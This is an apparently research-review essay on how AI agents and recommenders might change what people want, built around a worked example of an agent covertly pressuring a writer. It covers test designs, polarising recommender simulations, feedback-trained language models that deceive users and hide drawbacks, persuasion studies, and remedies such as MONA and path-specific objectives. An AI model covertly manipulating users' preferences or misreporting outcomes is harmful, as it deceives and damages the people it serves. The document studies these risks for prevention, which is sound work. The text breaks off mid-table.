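An agent that intends to change what someone wants isn't necessarily manipulating them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Defining all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would make the maths software manipulative.

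Carroll, Chan and colleagues organise the various definitions of manipulation around four properties:

- Incentive: changing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
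- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

They don't combine the four into a single definition, because each raises difficulties. A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to act on it, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits without one by imitating its training text. If the definition left out intent, it would include a system that did something manipulative once, by accident, while trying actions at random. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and a system may represent the world so differently from people that its plans don't look like plans to change anyone's mind, even when they have that effect.

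Philosophers also disagree about how much intent a manipulator needs. Under one definition, a manipulator influences someone's decision intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how. Her view is more useful for judging by-products, because an agent that shows clickbait doesn't intend to destroy the reader's trust but pursues a score without regard to that trust.

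Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. However, people can be unaware of many things, including how the system makes decisions, how developers trained it, or that a system is involved at all, and it isn't clear which of these matter. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warn against linking the two too closely, because relying on it sometimes backfires.

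To judge harm, an evaluator has to choose what to compare the person with. Comparing them with who they were at the start counts every change as harmful, even learning from the news. Comparing them with who they would have become without the system avoids that problem, but people can also become more polarised or more miserable on their own. If the harm done by an agent with the starting-reward objective is also measured by R_θ0, the agent's best policy can never leave the person worse off on average than inaction, because inaction is one of the policies it could have chosen. Derek's misery would then not count as harm, so an evaluator needs a measure of harm that is independent of the agent's score.

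### An open week and a covert week

Two versions of Nadia's first week show how much each property matters. In the open version, the agent tells her it could spend the week trying to make her more driven. It explains that she would probably finish about eight chapters instead of five, but would sleep less and see less of her friends. She thinks about it and agrees. In the covert version, the agent tells her every day about another writer's success, chosen to make her envious, and lets her think this is ordinary encouragement. Suppose both methods take a week and make her equally driven.

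The formal analysis so far does not distinguish the two versions of the week. The agent's incentive is the same in both, because it expects 8.1 chapters instead of 5. Its intent is also the same if it plans the week with her drive in mind, since guaranteeing that drive would remove its reason for either method. Holding her wants fixed gives 4.5 in both versions.

Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion here. The open version is persuasion, provided that Nadia understands what she is agreeing to. That is difficult, because she has to judge a future in which she will care less about the things she gives up. Her approval in week six would be weaker evidence, because the agent will have changed what she wants by then. The covert version is manipulation on any definition that relies on incentive, intent and covertness.

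If a definition also requires harm, whether the covert version meets it depends on how we count Nadia's lost evenings and sleep, which are the same in the open version. One could add that deceiving her is itself a harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report a similar argument that well-meant nudges, such as changing the default on an organ-donor form, may bypass the person's own deliberation even when the result is good.

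Another definition gives a different answer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies ways to expose manipulation in conversations with chatbots, defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. Nadia knows the agent's final objective, a book, because she asked for it. The agent hides only the intermediate aim of making her driven. If only the final objective counts, an agent that works faithfully for someone's original goal can never manipulate them in this sense, however much it conceals along the way. The definition is therefore useful for an agent with the starting-reward objective only if "objective" includes intermediate aims.

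Suppose instead that Nadia hears the agent's proposal and refuses, but the agent keeps pressing her. She is aware and doesn't agree, so this counts as coercion under the simple division. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a stricter account, in which coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable option. Nadia has another option, because she can still close her laptop. Open, persistent pressure like this fits neither category well, although the agent has the same reason for it as before.

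Under the starting-reward objective, the open and covert methods can score differently because asking gives Nadia a chance to refuse. Suppose she would agree with probability 0.7, and the agent respects a refusal and loses no time by asking. The open method then scores 0.7 × 8.1 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.17, while a covert method that always works scores 8.1. If a failed covert attempt still uses up the week, the covert method scores higher than asking only when it works more than about 74% of the time. So unless Nadia's starting reward function penalises concealment, an agent that is good enough at covert influence scores higher by not asking her.

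## Testing whether a trained agent does this

If covert pressure works on Nadia often enough, her agent's best policy is to press her without asking, but training doesn't always find the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make the same distinction for systems that choose what people see on news and social media sites. They call user tampering "learnable" if a system could raise its expected reward by influencing what users think. The system "exploits" user tampering only if the policy it has learned depends on that influence. An evaluator can establish on paper that tampering is learnable, but needs an experiment to find out whether a trained system exploits it.

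No published study appears to have run this test on an agent trained on a person's starting reward function, with people whose wants could change. Several experiments come close in some respects, and a description of the full test makes them easier to judge.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test has four ingredients:

- The developers record the reward function before the agent and the person meet, and leave it alone afterwards.
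- The evaluator measures what the person wants before and after, in the same way each time.
- A second group of people spends the same period without the agent, because people also change on their own.
- The developers train a comparison agent in the same way, except that a change in the simulated person's wants has no effect on what that person does.

The comparison agent is the hardest part of the test to provide. Kasirzadeh and Evans define theirs as the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. For an agent scored on the starting reward function, developers can instead train the comparison agent with simulated people whose wants can change but don't affect what they do. This also removes the agent's gain from changing what people want, and it lets the evaluator see changes that are by-products of the agent's behavior.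 The method would not work for an agent scored on real-time reward, because the person's wants affect that score directly.

A simulation of Nadia's project would keep two records. One holds what she wants now, which the agent can change. The other holds what she would have wanted without the agent, and only this one determines whether she finishes a chapter. After training, both agents work with people whose wants affect their actions as usual. The earlier test, which held wants fixed, kept the agent's policy and recalculated its score. In this test, the agent trains from the beginning, so it can learn a different policy.

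If training finds the best policy each time, the earlier calculations predict these results:

| Version of Nadia's project | Trained agent | Comparison agent | No agent | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing makes her driven, ten weeks | 100% driven | 0% | 0% | The agent changes her because it gains from the change |
| Planning the book also makes her driven, ten weeks | 100% driven | 100% | 0% | She changes, but the agent would act the same way without that gain |
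| She can cancel, ten weeks | 100% still want the book | 35% | 35% | The agent keeps her from changing because it gains by doing so |
| Pressing makes her driven, two weeks | 0% driven | 0% | 0% | The agent doesn't influence her |

The version in which Nadia can cancel shows why the test needs a group without the agent. Every Nadia who works with the trained agent wants the book at both the start and the end, so a before-and-after comparison finds no change. The agent's influence is visible only in comparison with the Nadias who work without it, about two thirds of whom lose interest.

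The comparison agent might also change people more than the agent being tested does. If disillusioned readers leave a clickbait site, a comparison agent trained on simulated readers who never leave would show clickbait freely, while the agent being tested might show less of it to keep its audience.

A finding of no influence is harder to interpret. The agent may have no incentive, may never have tried influence during training, or may be bad at it. To check for lack of skill, an evaluator can explicitly instruct the same underlying model to change what people want. If it succeeds, lack of skill is a less likely explanation. The evaluator can also vary the horizon. Nadia's agent should start pressing her when the project lasts three weeks or more, and a switch near that length would be strong evidence that the agent acts on the incentive.

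Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a single different recommendation in one possible state is enough to show that a system exploits user tampering. But two runs of the same training method can easily produce policies that differ somewhere by chance. The developers should therefore train several agents of each kind and check whether agents of different kinds differ more than agents of the same kind.

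An evaluator who can't retrain the agent can instead use Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention. The evaluator tests the agent with a version of Nadia who is already driven and will stay that way. If the agent stops pressing her, it was probably pressing her to make her driven.

### Trained agents that steer a partner

Agents can learn to steer a partner even when nobody rewards them for steering. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), two robot arms played air hockey, one as striker and one as blocker. The striker followed a rule of aiming away from where the blocker had last blocked. The blocker didn't know this rule and couldn't see where the striker was aiming, but it learned to predict the striker's next strategy from the previous round. It was trained to maximise its reward over many rounds, with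 a bonus for blocking shots on the left.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version that maximised only the current round's reward. The striker shot left, middle and right equally often against this version, but shot left 41% of the time against the full one. That is close to the maximum of 50%, because the striker always changed its aim between rounds. The full version averaged a reward of 1.15 per round and the other averaged 1.0, each ± 0.05. The full version blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, whereas an agent with no model of the striker's strategy blocked 44%.

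In a simulated chase, the agent even gave up some reward to gain influence, as Nadia's agent does when it gives up a week. The agent had to reach a hidden target on a circle. After each round, the target moved one way if the agent had stopped inside the circle and the other way if it had stopped outside. The version that considered only the current round went straight for the target. The full version deliberately stopped short or overshot, which earned it less reward in that round but trapped the target near the agent's starting point. In other simulations, where all of the other agent's strategies were equally useful, the two versions scored the same.

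The short-sighted version is a good comparison agent in these games because little carries over from one round to the next except the other agent's strategy. It would be a poor one for Nadia, because an agent that looks only one week ahead has no reason to make her driven or to help her plan the book. If she became driven only with the far-sighted agent, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the change itself served the agent's objective or was a side effect of helping her plan.

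The air hockey experiment shows a change in strategy but nothing that could count as a change in wants. The striker followed the same rule throughout, and the blocker learned to exploit it. The blocker was also scored on its own objective rather than on anything the striker had wanted at the start. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test the full version against people, but that version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when human shots were imperfect. Only the short-sighted version and the agent with no strategy model faced a human expert. The short-sighted version blocked 29 of 40 shots, and the agent with no strategy model blocked 18 of 40. These results don't show whether the robot could have influenced the expert.

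Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested influence on people using a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game in Carroll and colleagues' thought experiment about a player who might come to like onions. Their agents learned only from records of earlier games between two humans. In one task, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the human and walk away, and in one game the human dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup. Hong and colleagues verified that nobody had used this strategy in the recorded games. Some players had put plates down by mistake, others had picked up a plate that happened to be near, and the training method combined the two. A developer therefore can't rule out that an agent will learn to influence people by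 checking that its training data contains no deliberate influence.

A second experiment focused on lasting influence. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double the reward, and the agent estimated its partner's "latent strategy" from the last few moments of play. It learned to block the way to the onions when the partner seemed to be heading there, and to return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. This resembles the behavioural check for intention, because the agent stopped blocking once it was no longer needed to redirect the partner.

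Hong and colleagues then paired the agents with a scripted partner that always went for onions. The agent that estimated strategies had outscored the others with human partners, but with the scripted partner all the agents scored about the same. Its advantage therefore came from how the humans responded, not from doing its own share of the cooking better. This control is useful and requires no further training, but it is less informative than a comparison agent. It shows that the learned policy benefits from a responsive partner, but not which policy the agent would have learned without one.

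The reported scores were also much higher in the last 100 steps of a 400-step game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, since a game starts with empty pots and players improve with practice. Ten people took part, each playing about three games with each agent in each kitchen, and the same ten played in both experiments.

The experimenters didn't ask the players whether their wants had changed. The estimate of strategy summarized recent play and was trained in practice to predict the player's next action. A player who stops going for onions may have come to prefer tomatoes, may have guessed that tomatoes earn more, or may just be tired of finding the way blocked. Only the first is a change of preference, though the second would also count under the broad definition of θ, which includes beliefs. To find out which it was, the experimenters could have cleared the path,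 replaced the agent with a neutral partner and watched what the player did next. The experimenters also chose the scoring rule, and the human partner didn't necessarily know it.

The two experiments show that trained agents can find forms of influence that raise their score under a fixed scoring rule, even when the influence lowers the score at first. They leave open whether an agent would exert such influence by changing what a person wants.

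### Agents rewarded for clicks or approval

Other experiments do include changes in what users think, but they use a different reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender trained by Q-learning earns its reward from clicks. It shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. A left-wing or right-wing user who sees a post from the opposing side becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule is a deliberate simplification of findings that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

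The learned policy had three stages for left-wing users. The recommender first tested the user's reactions, mostly with left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts and collected clicks from the user, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use this strategy on the centrist user because it had no way to polarise them. The same stages appeared with users not encountered in training.

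A rough calculation shows why the reward matters. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing 30 left-wing posts would yield 12 expected clicks. If showing ten right-wing posts first raised the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post to the maximum of 0.75, following them with 20 left-wing posts would yield 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 expected clicks. If the score used the user's original chances of clicking, the same sequence would earn only 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9, and the recommender would score highest by not polarising anyone.

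As Carroll and colleagues point out, users click according to what they want at that moment, so a recommender trained on total clicks is closest to an agent with real-time reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead treat the reward function as a fixed rule for counting clicks, and the user as part of the world that the rule measures. Their description has the advantage of showing the causal route through the user's opinions and actions, which an agent with the starting-reward objective could also use. The simulation is therefore evidence that an ordinary learning method can find and use this route, but not that it would do so under a person's starting reward function.

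Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with random recommendations and with a simple rule that tries sources at random for ten posts, then keeps using the one that got the most clicks. The simple rule got a similar number of clicks without being designed to polarise anyone, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising policy. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that an agent won't learn to influence people just because the gain is small.

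Language models show a similar pattern when developers train them on users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to act on harmful desires they had expressed, such as a wish to take drugs. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

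Their test closest to Nadia's case involves simulated users who are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Each user decides after hearing the model's advice. Those who go ahead enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. As in Nadia's case, the reward depends on something the user does after the model has influenced them. But here the user gives the rating after the decision, so the model gains by making users easier to please. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tracked what users did and how users rated the model, but not what users wanted before and after.

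Their most important result for test design is that when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and gave everyone else appropriate answers. If an agent shifts what 2% of people want by 20 points on a 100-point scale and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by only 0.4 points. An evaluator should therefore look at how the changes are spread across people, and include people who are unusually easy to influence.

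Standard checks may not reveal the problem either. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on existing tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also gave the models a hidden space to write out their reasoning. Some of this reasoning was consistent with a strategy to manipulate users, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. A policy may therefore depend on influencing the user even if an evaluator finds no plan to do so in the model's reasoning.

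### What people say and what they want

Even with every group in place, the test can give the wrong result if the evaluator measures what people want by asking what they prefer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed people's stated preferences without changing the reward function behind them. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the feedback here is people's choices between pairs of examples. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving.

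Two people can apply the same scoring rules correctly and still prefer different paths. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. On the first path, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. On the second, it drives three moves towards the destination and picks up nothing, for −3. Someone who adds up the points on each path prefers the first, while someone who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second, because the vehicle can still finish with 40 points, compared with 36 after the detour.

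Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people from one of these standards to another. Displaying the relevant number beside each path had a clear effect in groups of about 40 people, and so did training people to calculate it, in groups of ten. The mildest method only changed the question. Participants asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved significantly towards adding up points, compared with those asked which path they preferred. Each of these groups had only nine people. A question about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to favour one standard significantly moved people towards a different one.

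An agent could have the same effect on Nadia. After ten weeks of hearing about her chapter count, she might judge each week by the chapters it produced. Her answers to a questionnaire would then give more weight to chapters, and a reward function learned from them would make her look driven, even if she cared no more about the book than before. The reverse could also happen, and she might give the same answers as before but work through every weekend.

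The group without the agent corrects for changes that happen to everyone, such as getting used to the questionnaire, but not for a way of answering that people pick up from the agent. The comparison agent helps only if it talks about chapters as much as the trained one does. The evaluator can reduce the risk by asking about the same want in several ways and by watching what people choose when the agent is absent and they have to give something up. For example, Nadia might have a free weekend and an invitation from her friends. If her answers and her choices both change, a real change in wants is the more likely explanation.

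The measurements should also be kept out of the agent's training data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. If Nadia thinks the questionnaire will change how her assistant behaves, she may answer with that in mind.

This difficulty also affects the recording of R_θ0. If the developers learn Nadia's starting reward function by asking one question and the evaluator later asks another, the two results may differ even though she hasn't changed.

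The delivery game avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers assigned the participants' reward function and so knew what it was. But this makes the game less suited to testing influence, because people have little reason to change their minds about the rules of a game. The wants they bring with them can change, but researchers never know those exactly.

### The ability to persuade

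An agent can have a strong incentive to change what someone wants but lack the skill to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on skill, from four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot, so the researchers could separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having a conversation and answering twice.

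Ordinary people moved participants' ratings by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after paid preparation and with cash prizes at stake. The AI systems moved them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

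Much of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI system can supply. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. An evaluator should therefore let the agent write as much and as fast as it will in real use, or the test may underestimate its influence.

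All of these systems were instructed to persuade, so the experiments show what they can do on request, but not that a system trained to help someone finish a book would choose to persuade. The persuaders also had a position to promote, and none was working toward what the other person had wanted at the start.

In the earlier calculations, pressing Nadia raises the agent's expected score over ten weeks if it works more than about 14% of the time. Trying to make her desire for the book permanent raises the score if it works more than about 29% of the time. If her wants were as easy to change as the policy opinions in this experiment, lack of skill would probably not stop the agent. The comparison is loose because some people would have changed their minds in any conversation. The researchers also took the second rating right after the conversation, while Nadia's agent needs a change that lasts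 for weeks and affects how she lives.

The last experiment measured actions as well as stated opinions. AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Donating costs the donor money, so this result is harder to dismiss as a change only in how people answer questionnaires. But a donation is a single act, and someone may donate without caring more about the cause than before.

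The design also suggests how many conversations a test would need. With about 1,000 for each group of human persuaders, the estimated effects have margins of error of roughly 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect the persuasion in these experiments, but a test of this size would probably miss an agent that influenced only the most vulnerable 2% of people and so moved the average by 0.4 points.

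### Building the missing experiment

A model trained with CollabLLM is already close to a comparison agent, because CollabLLM's simulated users have fixed goals and the model can't raise its training score by changing them. The test still needs a model trained in the same way, but with simulated users whose goals can change and affect what they do.

To build a test with simulated people, the developers would have to decide how those people change. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their own rule for polarisation, and their recommender learned to exploit it. The result shows what the training method does when influence works as assumed, but real people may respond differently. Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues could provide more realistic estimates of how much a conversation influences people, though researchers would have to follow people for weeks to measure lasting changes in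 what they want.

The cooking game would be a sensible place to start. The simulation can use Carroll and colleagues' rule for how the player's tastes change, so a first version needs no human participants. The developers could train one robot with simulated players who divide their time according to their current tastes, and a comparison robot with players who divide it according to the tastes they would have had without the robot. If only the first robot learned to block the way to the pot, it would be doing so to protect the player's original taste.

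The developers could then repeat the game with people, asking each player beforehand how much they enjoy the two jobs and scoring the robot by those answers. A taste for carrying onions can form within an afternoon, and losing it harms nobody. The low stakes matter because, as Kasirzadeh and Evans note, experiments on real users raise ethical questions. For example, researchers shouldn't try to make people give up their friends and sleep for a book.

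Records of assistants in everyday use can't replace such an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views, but those shifts don't show whether the system gained anything from causing them. People also choose how much to use an assistant, so the heaviest users may have been changing already. A company that trains its assistant over long conversations could learn more by giving a random group of users a version trained to look only one turn ahead, then asking both groups the same questions months later. If the groups wanted different things, that wouldn't prove that the assistant gains from the difference, because looking further ahead also makes an assistant better at planning. It would, however, be a good reason to pay for a proper comparison agent.

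## Removing the incentive, and what each remedy costs

If a test shows that Nadia's agent presses her because it gains by doing so, its developers can change how they score it, how far ahead it looks, or which policies it may use. Each change has a drawback, often the loss of help that Nadia would have welcomed. Without any remedy, the agent can expect 8.1 chapters over ten weeks if it makes her driven and 5 if it leaves her alone.

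### Charging for influence

The simplest remedy is to deduct more than 3.1 chapters from the agent's score for pressing Nadia, which is enough to protect her over a ten-week project. But the right deduction depends on the project's length, and a reward function in a DR-MDP can't apply it directly to a change in what she wants.

The developers can avoid that last limit by putting the penalty outside the reward function. Carroll and colleagues let an objective be any function U(ξ) of the whole trajectory ξ, which records the person's wants at every step along with the states and actions. They prove that every such objective corresponds to an ordinary MDP with the same best policies, in which the state stores the history and the agent receives its whole score at the end. So developers could count chapters with R_θ0 and then deduct c if Nadia no longer wants at the end what she wanted at the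 start.

That penalty also applies to changes the agent didn't cause. In the version where Nadia can cancel, she has a 65% chance of losing interest within ten weeks if the agent leaves her free. The penalty lowers the score for leaving her free from 3.26 to 3.26 − 0.65c, while making her desire permanent still scores 4.5, so the agent has even more reason to make it permanent. To avoid this, the developers have to predict how her wants would have changed without the agent and penalize only differences from that prediction. Most of the remedies below need the same prediction.

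### Shortening the horizon

An agent that looks only one or two weeks ahead leaves Nadia alone. If she can cancel, an agent that looks up to five weeks ahead leaves her free. The developers don't need a model of her mind to limit how far ahead the agent looks.

Agents that look only a short way ahead are less able to help. Suppose the agent can also spend a week helping the writer plan her book, and that a plan raises her weekly chance of finishing a chapter from 0.5 to 0.7 without making her driven. Over ten weeks, planning yields 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 chapters instead of 5. The week of planning loses 0.5 of a chapter and each later week gains 0.2, so planning raises the total only if the agent looks at least four weeks ahead. Pressing her raises the total if it looks at least three weeks ahead. Any horizon long enough to give this agent a reason to help with the plan therefore also gives it a reason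 to press her.

An agent with a short horizon still has an incentive to influence people in ways that immediately raise its score, such as clickbait. Carroll and colleagues list encouraging Derek to become a poet as an optimal policy even when the agent looks one step ahead. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait, but it may let a recommender learn how to addict its users.

A longer horizon doesn't always change the incentive to influence in the same direction. In a constructed example with real-time reward, inaction earns 1 at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, so it is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, influence is best exactly when the number of steps is odd. Carroll and colleagues don't expect to meet such extreme cases in practice, but a developer who has tested one horizon shouldn't assume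 that a shorter one is safer.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to keep the short horizon and recover some of the lost ability, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises only the reward for its present step, which combines the immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The overseer therefore supplies the foresight. In Nadia's case, an overseer who understands planning would credit a week of it with 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 chapters. This is more than the half chapter lost, so the agent would help her plan even though it never looks past the current week. If the overseer gives no credit for making her driven, the agent loses half a chapter by pressing her and gains nothing.

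The result now depends on the overseer, because any credit above 0.5 makes pressing worthwhile. An overseer who cares only about chapters would give it 3.6, and one who mistakes the pressure for encouragement might also approve. *MONA* proposes reducing "reward hacking" (earning high scores in ways the developers didn't intend) that takes many steps. In exchange, it accepts hacking within a single step, such as a week of disguised pressure, because single-step hacking should be easier to address.

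According to *MONA*, the agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies, because they bring no extra approval and probably have disadvantages. That argument is weaker if the agent can change the overseer. If Nadia gives her approval at the end of each week, the agent has had a week to influence her judgement. The developers could ask her to approve each week's plan beforehand, or have someone who never talks with the agent give the approval.

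### Forbidding any effect on her wants

A stricter remedy allows only policies under which the person's wants are exactly as likely to take each possible course as they would be if the agent did nothing. The agent chooses the highest-scoring of these. Carroll and colleagues combine this rule with real-time reward, which seems more acceptable to them once the agent can't influence the person. The rule works equally well with the starting-reward objective. Under it, the agent can't press Nadia, so she finishes an expected 5 chapters. Where she can cancel, the agent can't make her desire permanent, so the expected number of chapters it writes is 3.26.

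The rule applies regardless of why her wants change or whether she agrees. If planning the book would also excite her and make her driven, the agent can't help her plan, and she finishes 3.1 fewer chapters. It also can't carry out the open version of the week, even if she agrees to it. Carroll and colleagues list inaction as the best permitted policy in all five of their worked examples. The rule is especially unsuitable for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since changing the person for the better may be the main reason to build one.

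The rule may be too weak in one respect. It compares the probabilities of the different ways her wants might develop, but not the circumstances in which each occurs. Suppose the book needs only five chapters. An agent with fine control over her interest could arrange for her to lose interest in the later weeks mainly when the book is already finished. The overall probabilities could still be the same as if the agent did nothing, even though the agent would be deciding when she changes her mind.

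### Scoring acts as if her wants had developed naturally

Developers can stop the agent from gaining by an effect on Nadia's wants, instead of forbidding the effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part. Designers struggle to specify a reward for the delicate part, and an agent can easily harm it by acting on it deliberately. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, which it may be unethical even to rank.

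The agent's score for an act a is what it would earn if the act had its usual direct effects on the robust part, while the delicate part Z developed as it would have under some default act ā. In their notation, this is the score

U_π,Z_ā,a

where π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards and Z_ā is the course that Z would take under ā.

If Nadia's wants are the delicate part and leaving her alone is the default, the scores are the same as in the earlier test for a means, which also held her wants fixed. Pressing her scores 4.5, and leaving her alone scores 5. In the version where she can cancel, making her desire permanent scores 2.76, and leaving her free scores 3.26. The earlier test used these scores for diagnosis, but here the developers train the agent on them, so it does best to leave her wants alone in both versions.

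The proposal also helps explain why fixing the score isn't enough. Farquhar and colleagues treat freezing a model of someone's preferences as a special case of their approach, in which the delicate part of the state keeps its starting value. They point out that work on reward tampering often assumes that this part can't affect the rest of the state. Where that holds, a fixed score works. But Nadia's wants affect how many chapters exist, so the developers have to hold her wants at their natural course both when they predict the chapters and when they value them.

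In a small simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way and collects 1. When this second agent was given a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged the person by accident and then took the short path, because the person was no longer in the way. Its average reward was 1.43. The agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate state even though it has no reason to cause them. Similarly, if Nadia became driven for reasons of her own, her agent could adjust its help.

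Removing the incentive to change what a person wants doesn't prevent changes that are by-products of the agent's actions. Nadia's agent still helps her plan her book when planning also makes her driven, and Bob's agent still shows him conspiracy theories if he already believes in them, because these actions are worthwhile even without the change in wants.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called "stability": acts that aren't aimed at the delicate state must be unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves and face influence from many directions. But they add that this could fail if the content that most interests a user, given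 the user's present views, would also radicalise them. A single example can prove that a system is unstable, but how to prove that one is stable remains an open problem.

Their larger experiment uses an unstable system. In a simulation that David Krueger and co-authors had built, neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who get good recommendations are more likely to come back, and users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Periodically, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst, which favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

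Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy. One version used the users' starting preferences, another used preferences that changed naturally according to a simple rule, and a third used the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, the third slightly more than the others. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer.

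The preferences kept drifting, however. In this simulation, even random recommendations cause some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive did not reduce the drift from these sources. This is strong evidence that the remedy is incomplete, but the size of the remaining drift depends on how the simulation assumes people change.

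The score is also hard to compute because it depends on what would have happened if Nadia had gone through a week of pressure without becoming driven. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need a causal diagram and a way to observe the delicate state.

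The result can depend on what counts as delicate. If Derek's readiness to start writing is part of the delicate state, encouraging him achieves nothing while that readiness is held fixed, so the agent leaves him alone. If only his later aversion to poetry is delicate, the agent still encourages him into a life he will hate. The agent also gains nothing from any change in Nadia's wants, so it has no more reason to offer the open week than to impose the covert one.

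### Penalising shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep rewarding a recommender for satisfying users' current preferences but add two further terms. Let u_t be the user's preferences at step t, u_0 their starting preferences, and u_t^rnd the preferences they would have had with a recommender that chose at random. The recommender maximises the expected total of

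r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u_0) + ν₂ r(u_t^rnd)

Each r is the value of the item the user chose, judged by the preferences in brackets, and the developers set the weights ν₁ and ν₂. A recommender that makes people like items they would otherwise have disliked scores higher on the first term but lower on the other two.

The random recommender stands in for having no recommender at all. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues include it because scoring by the starting preferences alone would encourage a system to keep people as they are. They call both the starting preferences and those that would develop under the random recommender "safe shifts", meaning that they trust these preferences not to be particularly problematic but don't claim they are best for the user. To predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender, they train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what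 those people chose.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting around 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, which gives a recommender a reason to move them there. With equal weights, and with access to the users' true preferences, the average totals over a run were:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
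|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
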